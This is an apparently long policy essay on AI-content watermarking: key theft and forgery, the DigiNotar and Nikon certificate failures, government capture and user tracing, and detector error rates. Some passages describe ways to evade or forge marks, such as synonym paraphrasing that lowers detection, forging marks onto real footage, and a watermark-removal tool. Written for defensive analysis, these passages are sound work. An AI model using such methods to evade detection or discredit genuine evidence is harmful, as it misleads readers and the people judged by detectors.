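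Forging a watermark harms a detector's credibility more than removing one. The absence of a mark never proved that a person made a file, so removing a mark leaves readers no more misled than they would be by any other unmarked file. A forged mark makes a positive result wrong, and if forgeries become common, people will have less reason to believe correct positive results.

Young and colleagues propose a defence that combines a watermark with signed metadata. The watermark carries an identifier, which the checking tool uses to find the original picture's signed record in a database. If someone copies the watermark into another picture, that picture won't match the record. The tool reports a high-confidence match only for an exact copy of the original, so a cropped or compressed picture gets a weaker result.

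The database can also fail. If the tool can't reach it, the result may be "indeterminate" even when the watermark is readable. Young and colleagues leave open whether the records should be in one central collection or several.

### One key or twenty?

Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being stolen each year. In one market, a single key marks all the content. In another, twenty companies each use their own key to mark a twentieth of the content, and the thefts are independent.

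| | One key | Twenty keys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 2% | 33% |
| Chance of losing every key in a year | 2% | Practically zero |
| Expected share of content affected in a year | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one theft in ten years | 18% | 98% |

The chance that all twenty companies keep their keys safe for a year is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one theft. The chance that all twenty keys are stolen is 0.02²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁴. The expected share of content affected is 20 × 2% × 1/20, which is 2%, the same as with one key.

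On average, a thief would steal the single key once every fifty years and compromise all the content. With twenty keys, a theft would happen about every two and a half years, and each would affect 5% of the content. The chance of two or more thefts in the same year would be about 6%.

A newspaper that checks pictures would probably prefer twenty keys to one, because if one were stolen it could still rely on the other nineteen. Someone mainly worried about forgery might prefer a single key. A forger can use any company's mark to make a real photograph test as AI-generated, so the chance that the forger can get at least one key matters more than the share of content that key covers.

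The comparison changes if the companies differ in size. If one of the twenty produces half of all content, a single theft has a 2% chance each year of affecting half the market. The expected share of content affected each year is still 2%, but the other nineteen keys give much less protection than they seem to.

If a central custodian's better security reduced the yearly risk to 0.5%, the expected share would also fall to 0.5%. But a key that covers the whole market is worth more to a thief than one that covers a twentieth of it, so the custodian would probably face more capable attackers. The 2% figure is an illustration, and a real comparison would need evidence on the extent to which better security offsets the added risk from those attackers.

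The twenty companies may also share a weakness. Suppose they all use the same watermarking technique, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a flaw that defeats it regardless of the key. With separate keys, the yearly risk of total failure then rises from practically zero to at least 1%. With a single key, it rises from 2% to about 3%. Separate keys still help, but they can't bring the risk of total failure below the risk from the shared flaw.

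A single organisation could reduce that risk by using more than one technique. Gleichauf and Geer describe a computer security practice in which an operator installs two algorithms in advance and switches between them at random. If one fails, the other can take over immediately. With watermarks, about half the old content could still have a trustworthy mark after one technique failed. They caution that the practice can be expensive and that its value for watermarks needs further study. They also note that replacing an algorithm quickly requires central control and automated deployment, which favours a single operator.

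Several keys or techniques give little protection if one break-in exposes them all. DigiNotar ran its certificate services on eight servers, and an intruder took control of all of them.

### The DigiNotar break-in of 2011

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company whose certificates let a web browser confirm that it has reached the real google.com. According to Fox-IT, an intruder entered DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the protected part of its network on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

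The signing keys were stored in special hardware, but an intruder who controlled a server could use any of its active keys without extracting them. Similarly, an intruder who controlled an AI company's encoder could produce watermarked pictures without seeing the key.

On 19 July, DigiNotar restored a routine test that had not been working, and the test exposed the false certificates. DigiNotar revoked those it found and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the incident. It didn't immediately tell its customers or the authorities, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised it for this in the paper *Operation Black Tulip*.

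DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google. Attackers used it on a large scale from 4 August to intercept traffic between Google and its users, probably including email and passwords. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. The attack became public on 28 August, after a user in Iran got a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which made an extra check on Google's certificates.

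DigiNotar also ran a service that browsers could use to check whether a certificate was valid, but at first it approved the false ones. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the service to approve only certificates on a list of known genuine ones.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with logs on the same servers. DigiNotar's software may also have been able to produce false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. So nobody could reject just the false certificates and safely trust the rest. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that Google, Microsoft and Mozilla stopped trusting every certificate from DigiNotar.

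The Dutch state took operational control of DigiNotar on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The clean-up took longer because important services still depended on the certificates. DigiNotar's government certificates remained in force until 28 September and most of its other public certificates until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using some after that, with extra security measures.

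DigiNotar was only one of many certificate authorities, but the damage spread widely because browsers would accept a certificate for almost any website from any authority they trusted. A failure in the Netherlands therefore exposed Google's users in Iran. A watermark detector can avoid this problem by accepting each company's key only as evidence about that company's content. The case also gives reason to doubt that failures are independent, because the intruder left a signature that investigators had already found after a break-in at another authority, Comodo, in March 2011.

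Recovery would be harder with watermarks. DigiNotar's customers could replace their certificates with ones from another authority, but an AI company can't replace the watermark on a picture that strangers have already copied. Fox-IT could also estimate the number of victims, because their browsers had contacted DigiNotar to check the false certificate. If a newspaper published a detector's result based on a forged watermark, nobody would have a comparable record of the readers it misled.

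### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon's failure in 2025 began when one of its cameras signed pictures it should have rejected. On 27 August the company released an update that let its Z6 III camera add Content Credentials to photographs. Nikon presented the service as mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust in their work.

Soon afterwards, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the Nikon Z6 III sign a picture taken with an uncertified camera, and later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service.

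Nikon then decided to invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email in which Nikon warned users that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Honest photographers therefore lost their credentials along with anyone who had misused the camera.

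In principle, Content Credentials allow a more selective repair. C2PA says trusted timestamps make it possible to revoke only some of a certificate's signatures, depending on when the signer made them. If a key were stolen, signatures made before the theft could remain valid. Selective revocation was little use to Nikon, because its service apparently had the flaw from launch.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could replace a timestamp without the checking tools detecting the change. They also describe an unaltered file from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme that passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because of expired certificates. C2PA intends its records to remain verifiable after certificates expire.

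Nikon's revocation didn't immediately stop the misuse. According to PetaPixel, a camera with a certificate could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Checking tools also kept approving the pictures, because by default they didn't check whether Nikon had revoked the certificate. When Horshack turned that check on, the pictures failed.

The problem continued after Nikon had acted. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation of the camera's certificate to November 2025. When they later tested an AI image signed with a Z6 III in two officially approved tools, Adobe's reported a valid signature and Verifieddit reported an invalid one, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because checking with a certificate's issuer can reveal which file someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer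 tools to download lists of revoked certificates, but the standard forbids this. They say C2PA adopted some of their other proposals in version 2.3 of the standard.

A company that runs the only detector for its watermark could withdraw a stolen key much faster. Anthropic could stop accepting the stolen key on its own servers, and every approved tester would immediately get updated results. Nikon had to rely on checking tools that other organisations wrote and ran. An AI company would face the same difficulty if it let people download its detector.

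Nikon's certificates were on individual cameras, so if the fault had affected only one camera, Nikon could have revoked that camera's certificate without affecting the others. A watermark key, by contrast, may cover everything a model has produced for months or years.

Nikon's flaw made an AI-generated picture look like a real photograph, while a forged AI watermark makes a real photograph look AI-generated. A photographer whose credentials Nikon has revoked is no worse off than one who never had any, and can still offer the original files or a witness as evidence. If a picture carries a forged AI watermark, the photographer must first persuade people that the detector's result is misleading.

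## How could a government capture the system?

A government can capture a watermarking system without running it, by giving orders to whoever does. It could require watermarks to identify users, demand keys or records of what people have checked, change what a detector reports, exclude a provider it dislikes, or have genuine evidence declared AI-generated. Central control makes most of these actions easier, because a single order can affect every company's content. Dividing control among companies protects people less than it seems to, because one government can often give the same order to all of them.

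### Marks that identify the user

To trace a file to a person, a government needs a mark that varies from user to user, a record of which mark belongs to whom, and a way to read the mark. Many colour laser printers already produce such marks. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, decoded the grid of tiny yellow dots that some Xerox printers add to each page, and found that it recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, had agreed the scheme with manufacturers, and most buyers didn't know about it.

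The dots work equally well on documents unrelated to counterfeiting. In 2017 The Intercept, an American news site, published scans of a leaked intelligence report. Outside researchers used the dots, which anyone with a good scan could read, to work out which printer had produced the report and when. The FBI's published account of how it found the leaker, Reality Winner, relies on the intelligence agency's records, which only the agency and investigators had. Those records showed that six people had printed the report.

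An AI company could put a user number in a watermark's payload in the same way. Even a watermark with no payload can identify users if the provider gives each account its own key. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) tested this with twelve watermarks, including SynthID-Text, and up to 16 simulated accounts. All the accounts used the same prompts, so only the keys differed. An observer who held every key ran all the detectors on each output and chose the account with the highest score, if that score passed a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. With every watermark, the observer traced at least 96% of outputs to the right account.

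Sixteen is a small number of accounts, and the chance of a false match grows with the number of keys checked, as it does with the number of companies' detectors. In the green-list example, keeping the total chance of a false match at 1% across a million accounts would require about 140 favoured words in a 200-word passage. The example passage has 130, so it would fail. If the police had a list of 16 suspects, the passage would pass, because the threshold would be only about 123. Investigators with a shortlist therefore need much less text than a government that wants to monitor everybody, although 400 words with the same share of favoured words would be enough even for a million accounts.

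People without any watermark keys may also be able to identify which account produced a text. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on up to 4,000 labelled outputs from each of 16 accounts. It identified the source of new text correctly 73% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A version designed to detect one target account flagged all 100 of the target's outputs, but also 48 of 1,500 outputs from other accounts. If the target had written 100 of 100,000 posts, that error rate would produce about 3,200 wrong flags, and only 3% of all flags would be correct. These tests used one text watermark and didn't include edited or paraphrased text.

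The safeguard is to use the same key for all of a model's users. When the researchers did this, the classifier's accuracy fell to about that of guessing. Anthropic promises that its key, like its watermark, contains nothing about users, but outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has kept such a promise. They could open several accounts and train a classifier to tell the outputs apart, but Aremu and colleagues suspect that watermarks that preserve a model's word probabilities, as standard SynthID-Text does, would be harder to learn. A secret order to introduce separate keys might therefore go unnoticed unless an independent auditor could inspect the software that adds the mark.

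A legal ban on putting identifying information in watermarks would be stronger than a promise not to do so. Srinivasan points out that under the commitments the White House announced in 2023, AI companies "need not" include such information, which left them free to include it. A government order to identify users would be more powerful if one organisation ran the encoder for every company, though that organisation would still need each company's account records to match a watermark's number to a name.

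### How China and India trace content to a service

China and India require AI-generated files to carry marks that can be traced to the service that made them. Neither country's labelling rules require the mark to include the user's name, but a service with the right records can supply that name.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Measures for the Identification of Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) jointly with the industry ministry, the broadcasting regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The rules require visible labels on content that might mislead people and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files, but only encourage watermarks, according to the full translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

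A mandatory national standard in China sets the format of the hidden label. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the label must contain the provider's name or code and a unique number for the item. It also has fields for the platform that distributes the item, the number that platform assigns to it, and whether the content is AI-generated, may be, or is only suspected to be. The standard leaves space for a digital signature but doesn't require one, so somebody could alter an unsigned label without stealing a key.

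The item number could work as a user identifier if the provider records who made each item. China's 2022 rules on synthetic media separately require providers to verify their users' real identities. The labelling measures let a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep the relevant logs on that user for at least six months.

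Platforms must check a file's metadata and add a visible notice if it identifies the file as AI-generated. If the metadata doesn't, but the user declares the file to be AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If a platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected of being AI-generated. App stores must check how apps that offer generative AI label content. The measures also forbid people from maliciously removing, altering or faking labels, or from providing tools for doing so.

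Yu Yonghe, who heads the regulator's technology bureau, says in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that the system is meant to show which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where. According to the regulator's own preliminary figures, major services labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, and major platforms added notices to over 220 million. The regulator chose metadata because many smaller platforms lacked the skills to use watermarks. To keep costs down, it recorded only the latest platform and did not make AI detection compulsory. It now plans further work on watermarks and on getting platforms to recognise one another's hidden labels.

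India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026 (The Gazette of India, 2026). They cover realistic images, audio and video, but not text. According to LawWeb's *India Just Drew a Red Line on Deepfakes* (2026), services must prominently label lawful synthetic content. Where technically feasible, they must also add permanent metadata or another technical mark that uniquely identifies the service's "computer resource", meaning the system that made or altered the file.

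Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) notes that services offering AI tools must warn users that if they misuse the tools, they can be identified to victims and reported to the authorities. A victim or police officer could follow the identifier to the service and then ask for the user's name. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical measures to check the answers.

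| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Metadata with a provider code and item number; watermark optional | Permanent metadata or another technical mark, with an identifier for the service's system |
| User's name in the mark | Not required | Not required |
| Platform checks | Read metadata and label confirmed, possible and suspected AI content | Large platforms check users' declarations and label synthetic content |
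| Who adds the marks | Each provider | Each service |

Both systems divide the technical work among many companies, and neither set of rules puts a national body in charge of every company's watermark keys. But both governments decide what the marks must contain. Nemecek and colleagues caution that a directive approach like China's doesn't guarantee consistent enforcement or robust marks.

### Demands for keys and query logs

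A government with a text watermark's key could test any passage without telling the company which passages interested it. If the watermark used a separate key for each account, access that a court had allowed for one investigation could become continuing surveillance. Aremu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an authority keeps the keys and the list of accounts after the investigation ends. The authority could then recognise the same people's later writing wherever it appeared.

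The US government tried to arrange access to keys in advance through the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, but the government would split a copy of each chip's key between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both parts and decrypt the call.

The plan failed for technical and commercial reasons. Each call carried a field that helped investigators recover its key, with a 16-bit checksum to stop users from tampering with it. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until one passed the checksum, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, and investigators couldn't use the false field to decrypt it. Privacy groups and technology companies opposed the chip,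 few people bought products that used it, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

A government that held an ordinary watermark key could forge marks as well as detect them, a danger beyond the eavesdropping that a Clipper key would have allowed. Splitting the key between two agencies, as with Clipper, would do little to stop a government from misusing it, because both of Clipper's keyholders belonged to the same executive branch.

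Police can get some information from a watermark without holding the key. Anthropic considers law enforcement agencies, among other bodies, for access to its text detector. Since Claude's watermark identifies only the model, police can't identify a suspect from a positive result. They can learn which company to ask for account records, so the watermark partly serves the same purpose as China's provider code. If the company runs the test, it can see how often the police use the detector and can withdraw their access.

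Query logs instead expose the people who check content. A journalist who submits a leaked audio recording to a detector reveals that they have it, perhaps before publishing anything. Google's portal keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. If that signature works like a hash, officials with an identical copy of the recording could ask Google whether anyone had submitted it in that time. They could learn who submitted it only if Google had linked the signature to the account used to sign in.

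Central control would make it easier for a government to see what journalists are checking, because one log could cover every newsroom's checks of every company's content. The operator could delete its logs or never create them, but a court can override a deletion policy. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. A detection service would be safer if it never received journalists' names, because any records it was ordered to keep would then reveal less.

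### The case for letting investigators in

A ban on all tracing would also protect blackmailers. If someone uses an AI service to make sexual images of a classmate, the victim has good reason to want to know who made them, and the police may have no evidence other than the watermark. Aremu and colleagues accept using a watermark to attribute a file in an authorised investigation, but they object to doing this repeatedly without limits on purpose and time.

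The argument that user-identifying marks add little rests on the logs AI companies already keep of which account made each request. Those logs are enough to meet many legitimate demands to identify a user. A company with a copy of the blackmailer's picture could search its records for it, if it had kept them, and give the police the account details under a court order. But the logs stay with the company, which can challenge the order, while a user-identifying mark travels with the file and anybody who gets the means to read it can use it.

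It therefore seems better to keep the user's identity in the company's records than in the watermark. Investigators would need a separate order for each case, and the company could delete old records and still detect old watermarks. If each account had its own key, the company would have to keep every key to detect old watermarks, although it could destroy the list connecting keys to names. Changing the keys regularly would help only if an observer couldn't connect each user's old key with the new one.

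### Orders to change a result

A government could order a detector's operator to return false results for particular files. It would need power over the operator and, to keep this secret, the silence of the staff who made the change. The order most useful to the government might be to report no watermark in its own AI-generated propaganda. Users know that a negative result doesn't rule out AI, so they would have little reason to suspect interference.

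If a government ordered a detector's operator to return false results for a list of files, routine testing would probably miss it. A newsroom that checked the detector with its own marked pictures would get correct answers, because only the listed files would produce false ones. To detect the tampering, someone would have to test a suspicious file with a second detector for the same watermark. OpenAI's pictures have two public detectors, so officials would have to influence both Google and OpenAI, whereas a single order would be enough if one operator ran the only detector.

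Informal guidance can have a similar effect if companies face penalties for ignoring it. In August 2026 an Indian official told Hindustan Times that the country's technology ministry might bring in a proposed rule (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). Online services would have to comply with the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action. The proposal isn't specific to watermarks, but a rule like this might let a ministry change how platforms interpret detection results without writing a new regulation each time.

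The signed records available under Europe's Code would help expose a change to the detector. If a newspaper had a record that a file tested positive on Monday, an unexplained negative result on Friday would be suspicious. If the operator also had to publish every change and the reason for it, it could cite that duty when refusing an official's request for a secret one. Neither measure helps with a file that was on the government's list before anyone tested it.

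### Excluding a provider

Whoever keeps a registry of trusted detectors can remove a company from it. The company's models could still mark their output, but checking tools that relied on the registry would no longer look for the mark. Removal would be easiest if one organisation kept the only registry, especially if platforms refused content from unregistered providers. A government can also use another business to control access to the market. In China, for example, app stores check AI apps' labelling documents and may keep out an app whose documents are unsatisfactory.

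Srinivasan suggests ICANN as a model. On 28 February 2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains, including .ru, and to shut down the servers in Russia that sit at the top of the domain name system. This might have stopped millions of Russian websites and email addresses from working. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March, saying that ICANN had no power to impose sanctions and that its policies didn't allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative.

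ICANN's refusal suggests that a central organisation can resist political pressure if it has a narrow job and clear rules. A start-up that depended on a government's contracts might have found it harder to refuse. Even if ICANN had agreed, that might not have been enough, because twelve organisations run the servers at the top of the system.

Ukraine could only make a request, but ICANN is a non-profit based in California, and an order from an American court would have been much harder to refuse. In an earlier American case, victims of terrorism tried to seize Iran's .ir domain from ICANN to collect damages. A US appeals court rejected the claim in 2016, largely because of the harm to other people who relied on the domain name system. ICANN kept control of the .ir entry because the court agreed with it, but a different ruling could have forced it to act.

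A watermark registry could copy ICANN's strengths by publishing its conditions for admission and removal and by giving excluded companies an independent appeal. Developers of checking tools should also be free to add detectors that aren't on the registry. People could then still check a removed company's watermarks, though less conveniently.

### Real footage declared artificial

A government, like a key thief, could discredit a genuine video by forging an AI watermark on a copy of it. The government would need only one provider's key, so having twenty providers gives it more places to obtain one, and the results from the other nineteen detectors wouldn't contradict the forged watermark.

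Officials may not need a watermark to have a genuine video labelled or removed as fake. In China, a video can get the "suspected" label because a platform judges that it contains traces of AI. India prohibits synthetic media that falsely portray real-world events in a deceptive way, and platforms have three hours, down from 36, to act on a government or court order to remove unlawful content. If an official called a genuine video a deepfake, there would be little time for the person who filmed it to find the original file or for independent experts to examine it.

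The Indian government can also do its own detection. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) reports that the government has introduced the tools Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, and SAHYOG, a portal for centralised removal notices. A government with such tools could judge a video and order its removal without asking the AI company whether the video carried a mark. The same tools could help victims of real deepfakes, who may already find three hours slow.

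WITNESS helps people use video as evidence of human rights abuses. In its response to a draft of India's rules, WITNESS (2025) warned that platforms would remove lawful videos to avoid liability. It asked that platforms explain removals to the users affected, give them a way to appeal, and report how much content they removed and why. It also urged the ministry to drop the automatic checking of users' declarations because AI detection is unreliable.

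The final rules exclude routine editing, translation and accessibility work that doesn't change the meaning, which partly addresses WITNESS's complaint that the draft was too broad. They keep the checks on users' declarations. Platforms that remove content in line with the rules also don't lose their legal protection for what users post. A platform that isn't sure about a video therefore takes less legal risk by removing it than by leaving it up.

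Signed metadata could help prove that footage is real, but it creates its own opportunities for capture. C2PA's harms assessment, which WITNESS helped to develop, covers how governments and others could use Content Credentials for surveillance or to suppress journalism, and the harm to people who can't or choose not to use the technology. If a government accepted only videos with a named author's credentials, someone filming a protest would have to give up their anonymity for the video to be accepted.

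C2PA responds mainly by making the author's identity optional and letting people remove some information from a file's record. These choices protect a witness only if courts, newsrooms and platforms continue to consider footage without a name or any credentials. Footage from several people, the original files and examination by experts in another country could also help counter a false official verdict.

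### Would many companies resist better than one?

Dividing control makes some abuses harder to hide. Suppose a government secretly orders twenty companies to identify their users, and each company has a 10% chance of refusing and telling the public. If the companies decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, compared with 10% for a single organisation.

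But the companies may not decide independently. If a court rules that the order is lawful, the same ruling could bind all twenty. US law also allows gag orders with some demands for customer records, so a company might break the law by revealing the demand. The calculation applies much better to pressure that companies are free to resist than to a valid order.

A government also doesn't always need all twenty companies. To identify the author of one ChatGPT picture, it would need only OpenAI's cooperation. To forge a watermark on a real photograph, it could pressure the company least able to resist. Separate control helps most against mass surveillance, because an order to one company wouldn't affect the others' users. But the government could give the same order to one company after another, starting with those that have the most users.

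Many of those companies are American, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Of the four companies whose marks Google's portal covers, only Kakao is based outside the United States. A US federal law could reach most of the major watermarks, whether the companies shared one key or used many. Foreign governments also have some power over these companies, because they can make compliance a condition of doing business in their countries.

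Political protections can also change quickly. Nemecek and colleagues note that in 2025 the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, including its support for watermarking. A future administration could just as easily decide that watermarks should identify users, and voluntary promises would not bind it.

Dividing control between countries would be a better defence than dividing it between companies in the same country. If using a key required the agreement of custodians in the United States, Switzerland and South Korea, no one government could compel all three. But investigations would take longer, and governments that cooperated closely could still obtain the key together. The arrangement would also protect only the existing key. The American government would not need the foreign custodians' agreement to order an American company to start using a different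 watermark, with a number for every user.

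## Can a company be trusted to judge its own output?

A company shouldn't be the only judge of its own output. It can test for its watermark better than anyone else because it holds the key. But outsiders can't check most of its results, and it may lose customers who don't want their use of AI to be detectable. Even when a result is accurate, someone else has to decide whether a student, for example, broke the rules, because a watermark can't show that.

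### What a result shows

According to Anthropic, a positive watermark test shows only that Claude was probably involved, not who owns the text or counts as its author. If a novelist writes a chapter in Portuguese and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the story is the novelist's.

A detection result also can't show how much of a text came from a model. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's textGrain paper, made this point to 樊 in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026) and described a watermark as a lead for investigators.

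The green-list method shows why. In the earlier example, 65% of the words in the marked passage were favoured. Suppose a student writes a 1,000-word essay and a model rewrites half of it, leaving an equally strong mark in that half. The expected count is 500 × 0.65 + 500 × 0.5 = 575 favoured words, which gives a z-score of about 4.7, above the threshold of 4. A model that wrote all 1,000 words on a subject that allows less choice of words could also produce 575. Both essays would get the same score, so the score alone would not show whether the student wrote half the essay or none of it.

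The advertised false positive rate applies only to text with no watermark, so it doesn't cover an essay partly rewritten by AI. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) found few published error rates for such mixed text. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that AI editing could cause a mostly human passage to be flagged. A university that lets students use AI to polish their English but not to draft would therefore learn little from a positive result.

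A negative result is weak evidence too. 樊 reports that in OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing one word in ten with a synonym cut textGrain's detection rate from 92% to 66%. A student could make that many changes in a few minutes.

### How often is a positive result right?

The answer depends on how many of the tested passages carry the mark. Take a detector that finds 80% of marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, which is about what OpenAI reported for 200-token psychology texts. If a university tests 10,000 passages, it can expect these results:

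| Share of passages that are marked | Marked passages flagged | Unmarked passages flagged | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 45% |

If p is the share of content that is marked, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of positive results that are correct is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

The detector is equally accurate in both rows. In the second, more than half of the accused students would have submitted unmarked work, because there was much more of it to misjudge. The company can publish d and f, but it doesn't know p. A lecturer who tests only suspicious essays may be closer to the first row, and a university that tests every essay may be closer to the second.

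The same arithmetic applies to negative results. In the first row, 9,110 passages test negative, and 200 of them, or about 2%, carry a mark that the detector missed. But if another 1,000 of the unmarked passages came from other companies' models, about 13% of the passages that tested negative would be AI-generated.

### When 1% isn't 1%

The real false positive rate may be higher than the advertised one. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that many watermarks guarantee their rate only as an average over all possible keys, whereas a company uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flagged human writing and the other 10% flagged a tenth of it, the average would be 1%, but a company that drew one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%.

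The researchers tested 1,000 keys for each watermark on collections of unmarked content, usually 10,000 items each. With the green-list method, around 10% of keys wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of ordinary web text when the target was 1%. A bad key happens to favour common pairs of words, so almost everything people write contains more favoured words than expected. The researchers' own version of textGrain wrongly flagged about 1% on average, but some keys had more than twice that rate.

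SynthID-Text's more powerful detector has no formula for its false positive rate, so its operator has to set the threshold by testing a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues did this with web pages. The threshold worked on similar pages, but on Python code the detector wrongly flagged more than a third of unmarked samples, averaged across keys. The error rate also rose as the test text became more recent than the sample. Google and Anthropic may have used broader samples, but they haven't published how their detectors work in practice.

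Such errors would greatly change the example above. If the actual false positive rate were 3%, only 75% of positive results would be right in the first row and 21% in the second.

For watermarks with a formula, the researchers recommend a much stricter threshold. To keep the overall risk below 1%, a company would set the average false positive rate across keys at 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%. At most 0.5% of keys could then have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise the average would be higher. This threshold is roughly as strict as the green-list threshold of 4. It reduces detection only slightly in passages of 1,000 tokens but more in short ones. It doesn't fix the SynthID detector that depends on a sample, and the researchers advise against using that detector where a false accusation would do serious harm.

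The company can measure the false positive rate of its own key, but according to Nemecek and colleagues, no company has published how it calibrated its detector. An approved university could make a rough check by submitting 10,000 essays from 2015, before students had language models. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 100 should test positive. If 300 did, the university would have good reason not to use the detector against anyone.

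### Who sets the threshold, and who hears an appeal?

The provider normally sets the detection threshold, although someone else suffers the consequences of a mistake. Nemecek and colleagues note that existing detectors calculate a score, but their public interfaces show only a verdict. If approved testers received the score, a university could demand stronger evidence than a newsroom that was only deciding whether to investigate.

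A single threshold may also work better for some groups than for others. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (Räz, 2024) argues that a watermark's strength may vary with language, subject and style, because these may affect how much choice a model has over its words. One estimate Räz cites put the unpredictability of James Joyce's novels at more than twice that of the King James Bible. People who mostly read standardised texts, or texts in small languages, may therefore encounter more undetected AI writing. Räz presents this as a conjecture that needs testing. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages that found uneven detection, but no provider has published results by language for its own system.

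An accused student may need to argue that the detector was wrong, or that it was right but the student used AI in a permitted way. A university can judge the second claim by looking at drafts, notes and its own rules, but it can't properly judge the first because it has neither the watermark key nor the calibration data. Nemecek and colleagues object that the company will calibrate the detector, decide who may use it and settle disputes about its results, so the student can challenge a result only with the help of the company that produced it. They call for a way to dispute results that doesn't depend on the company alone.

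Courts are better prepared than lecturers to interpret a watermark result. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that lawyers would have to explain the result at trial, experts could contest it and an impartial judge would oversee the process, although courts misread forensic evidence too. A lecturer who is told that an essay has a 68% chance of containing AI text has none of this help, and may simply conclude that the student cheated.

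At a minimum, a university could refuse to punish anyone on a watermark result alone. It could also give the student the passage tested, the score, the threshold and the detector's version, and ask the provider to test other work by the same student.

### The watermark OpenAI didn't release

In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a text watermark for ChatGPT and was withholding it. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), employees had argued about the project for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about one. A person familiar with it said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". The method was reportedly 99.9% effective, but the company was torn between its commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

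A survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal passage quoted by Willison (2024). But another OpenAI survey found that the technology would put off nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users, as Columbia Journalism Review notes.

OpenAI gave technical reasons in public. In a statement quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, it called the method highly accurate and effective against local changes, but less robust against translation and wholesale rewording. Nemecek and colleagues report that OpenAI also raised concerns at the time that even a low error rate would produce many false flags at ChatGPT's scale, and that detection could affect non-native speakers most, since they rely more on AI to help them write.

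These were real problems, but they probably don't explain the whole delay. textGrain is also weak against rewording, and OpenAI announced it in October 2026 anyway, after European law had begun to require marking. OpenAI still doesn't mark ChatGPT's text by default outside the EU.

The fear of losing users had some basis. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the business press reported that users were cancelling their subscriptions in protest when Anthropic announced Claude's watermark in August 2026. A tool meant to remove the watermark received more than ten thousand endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

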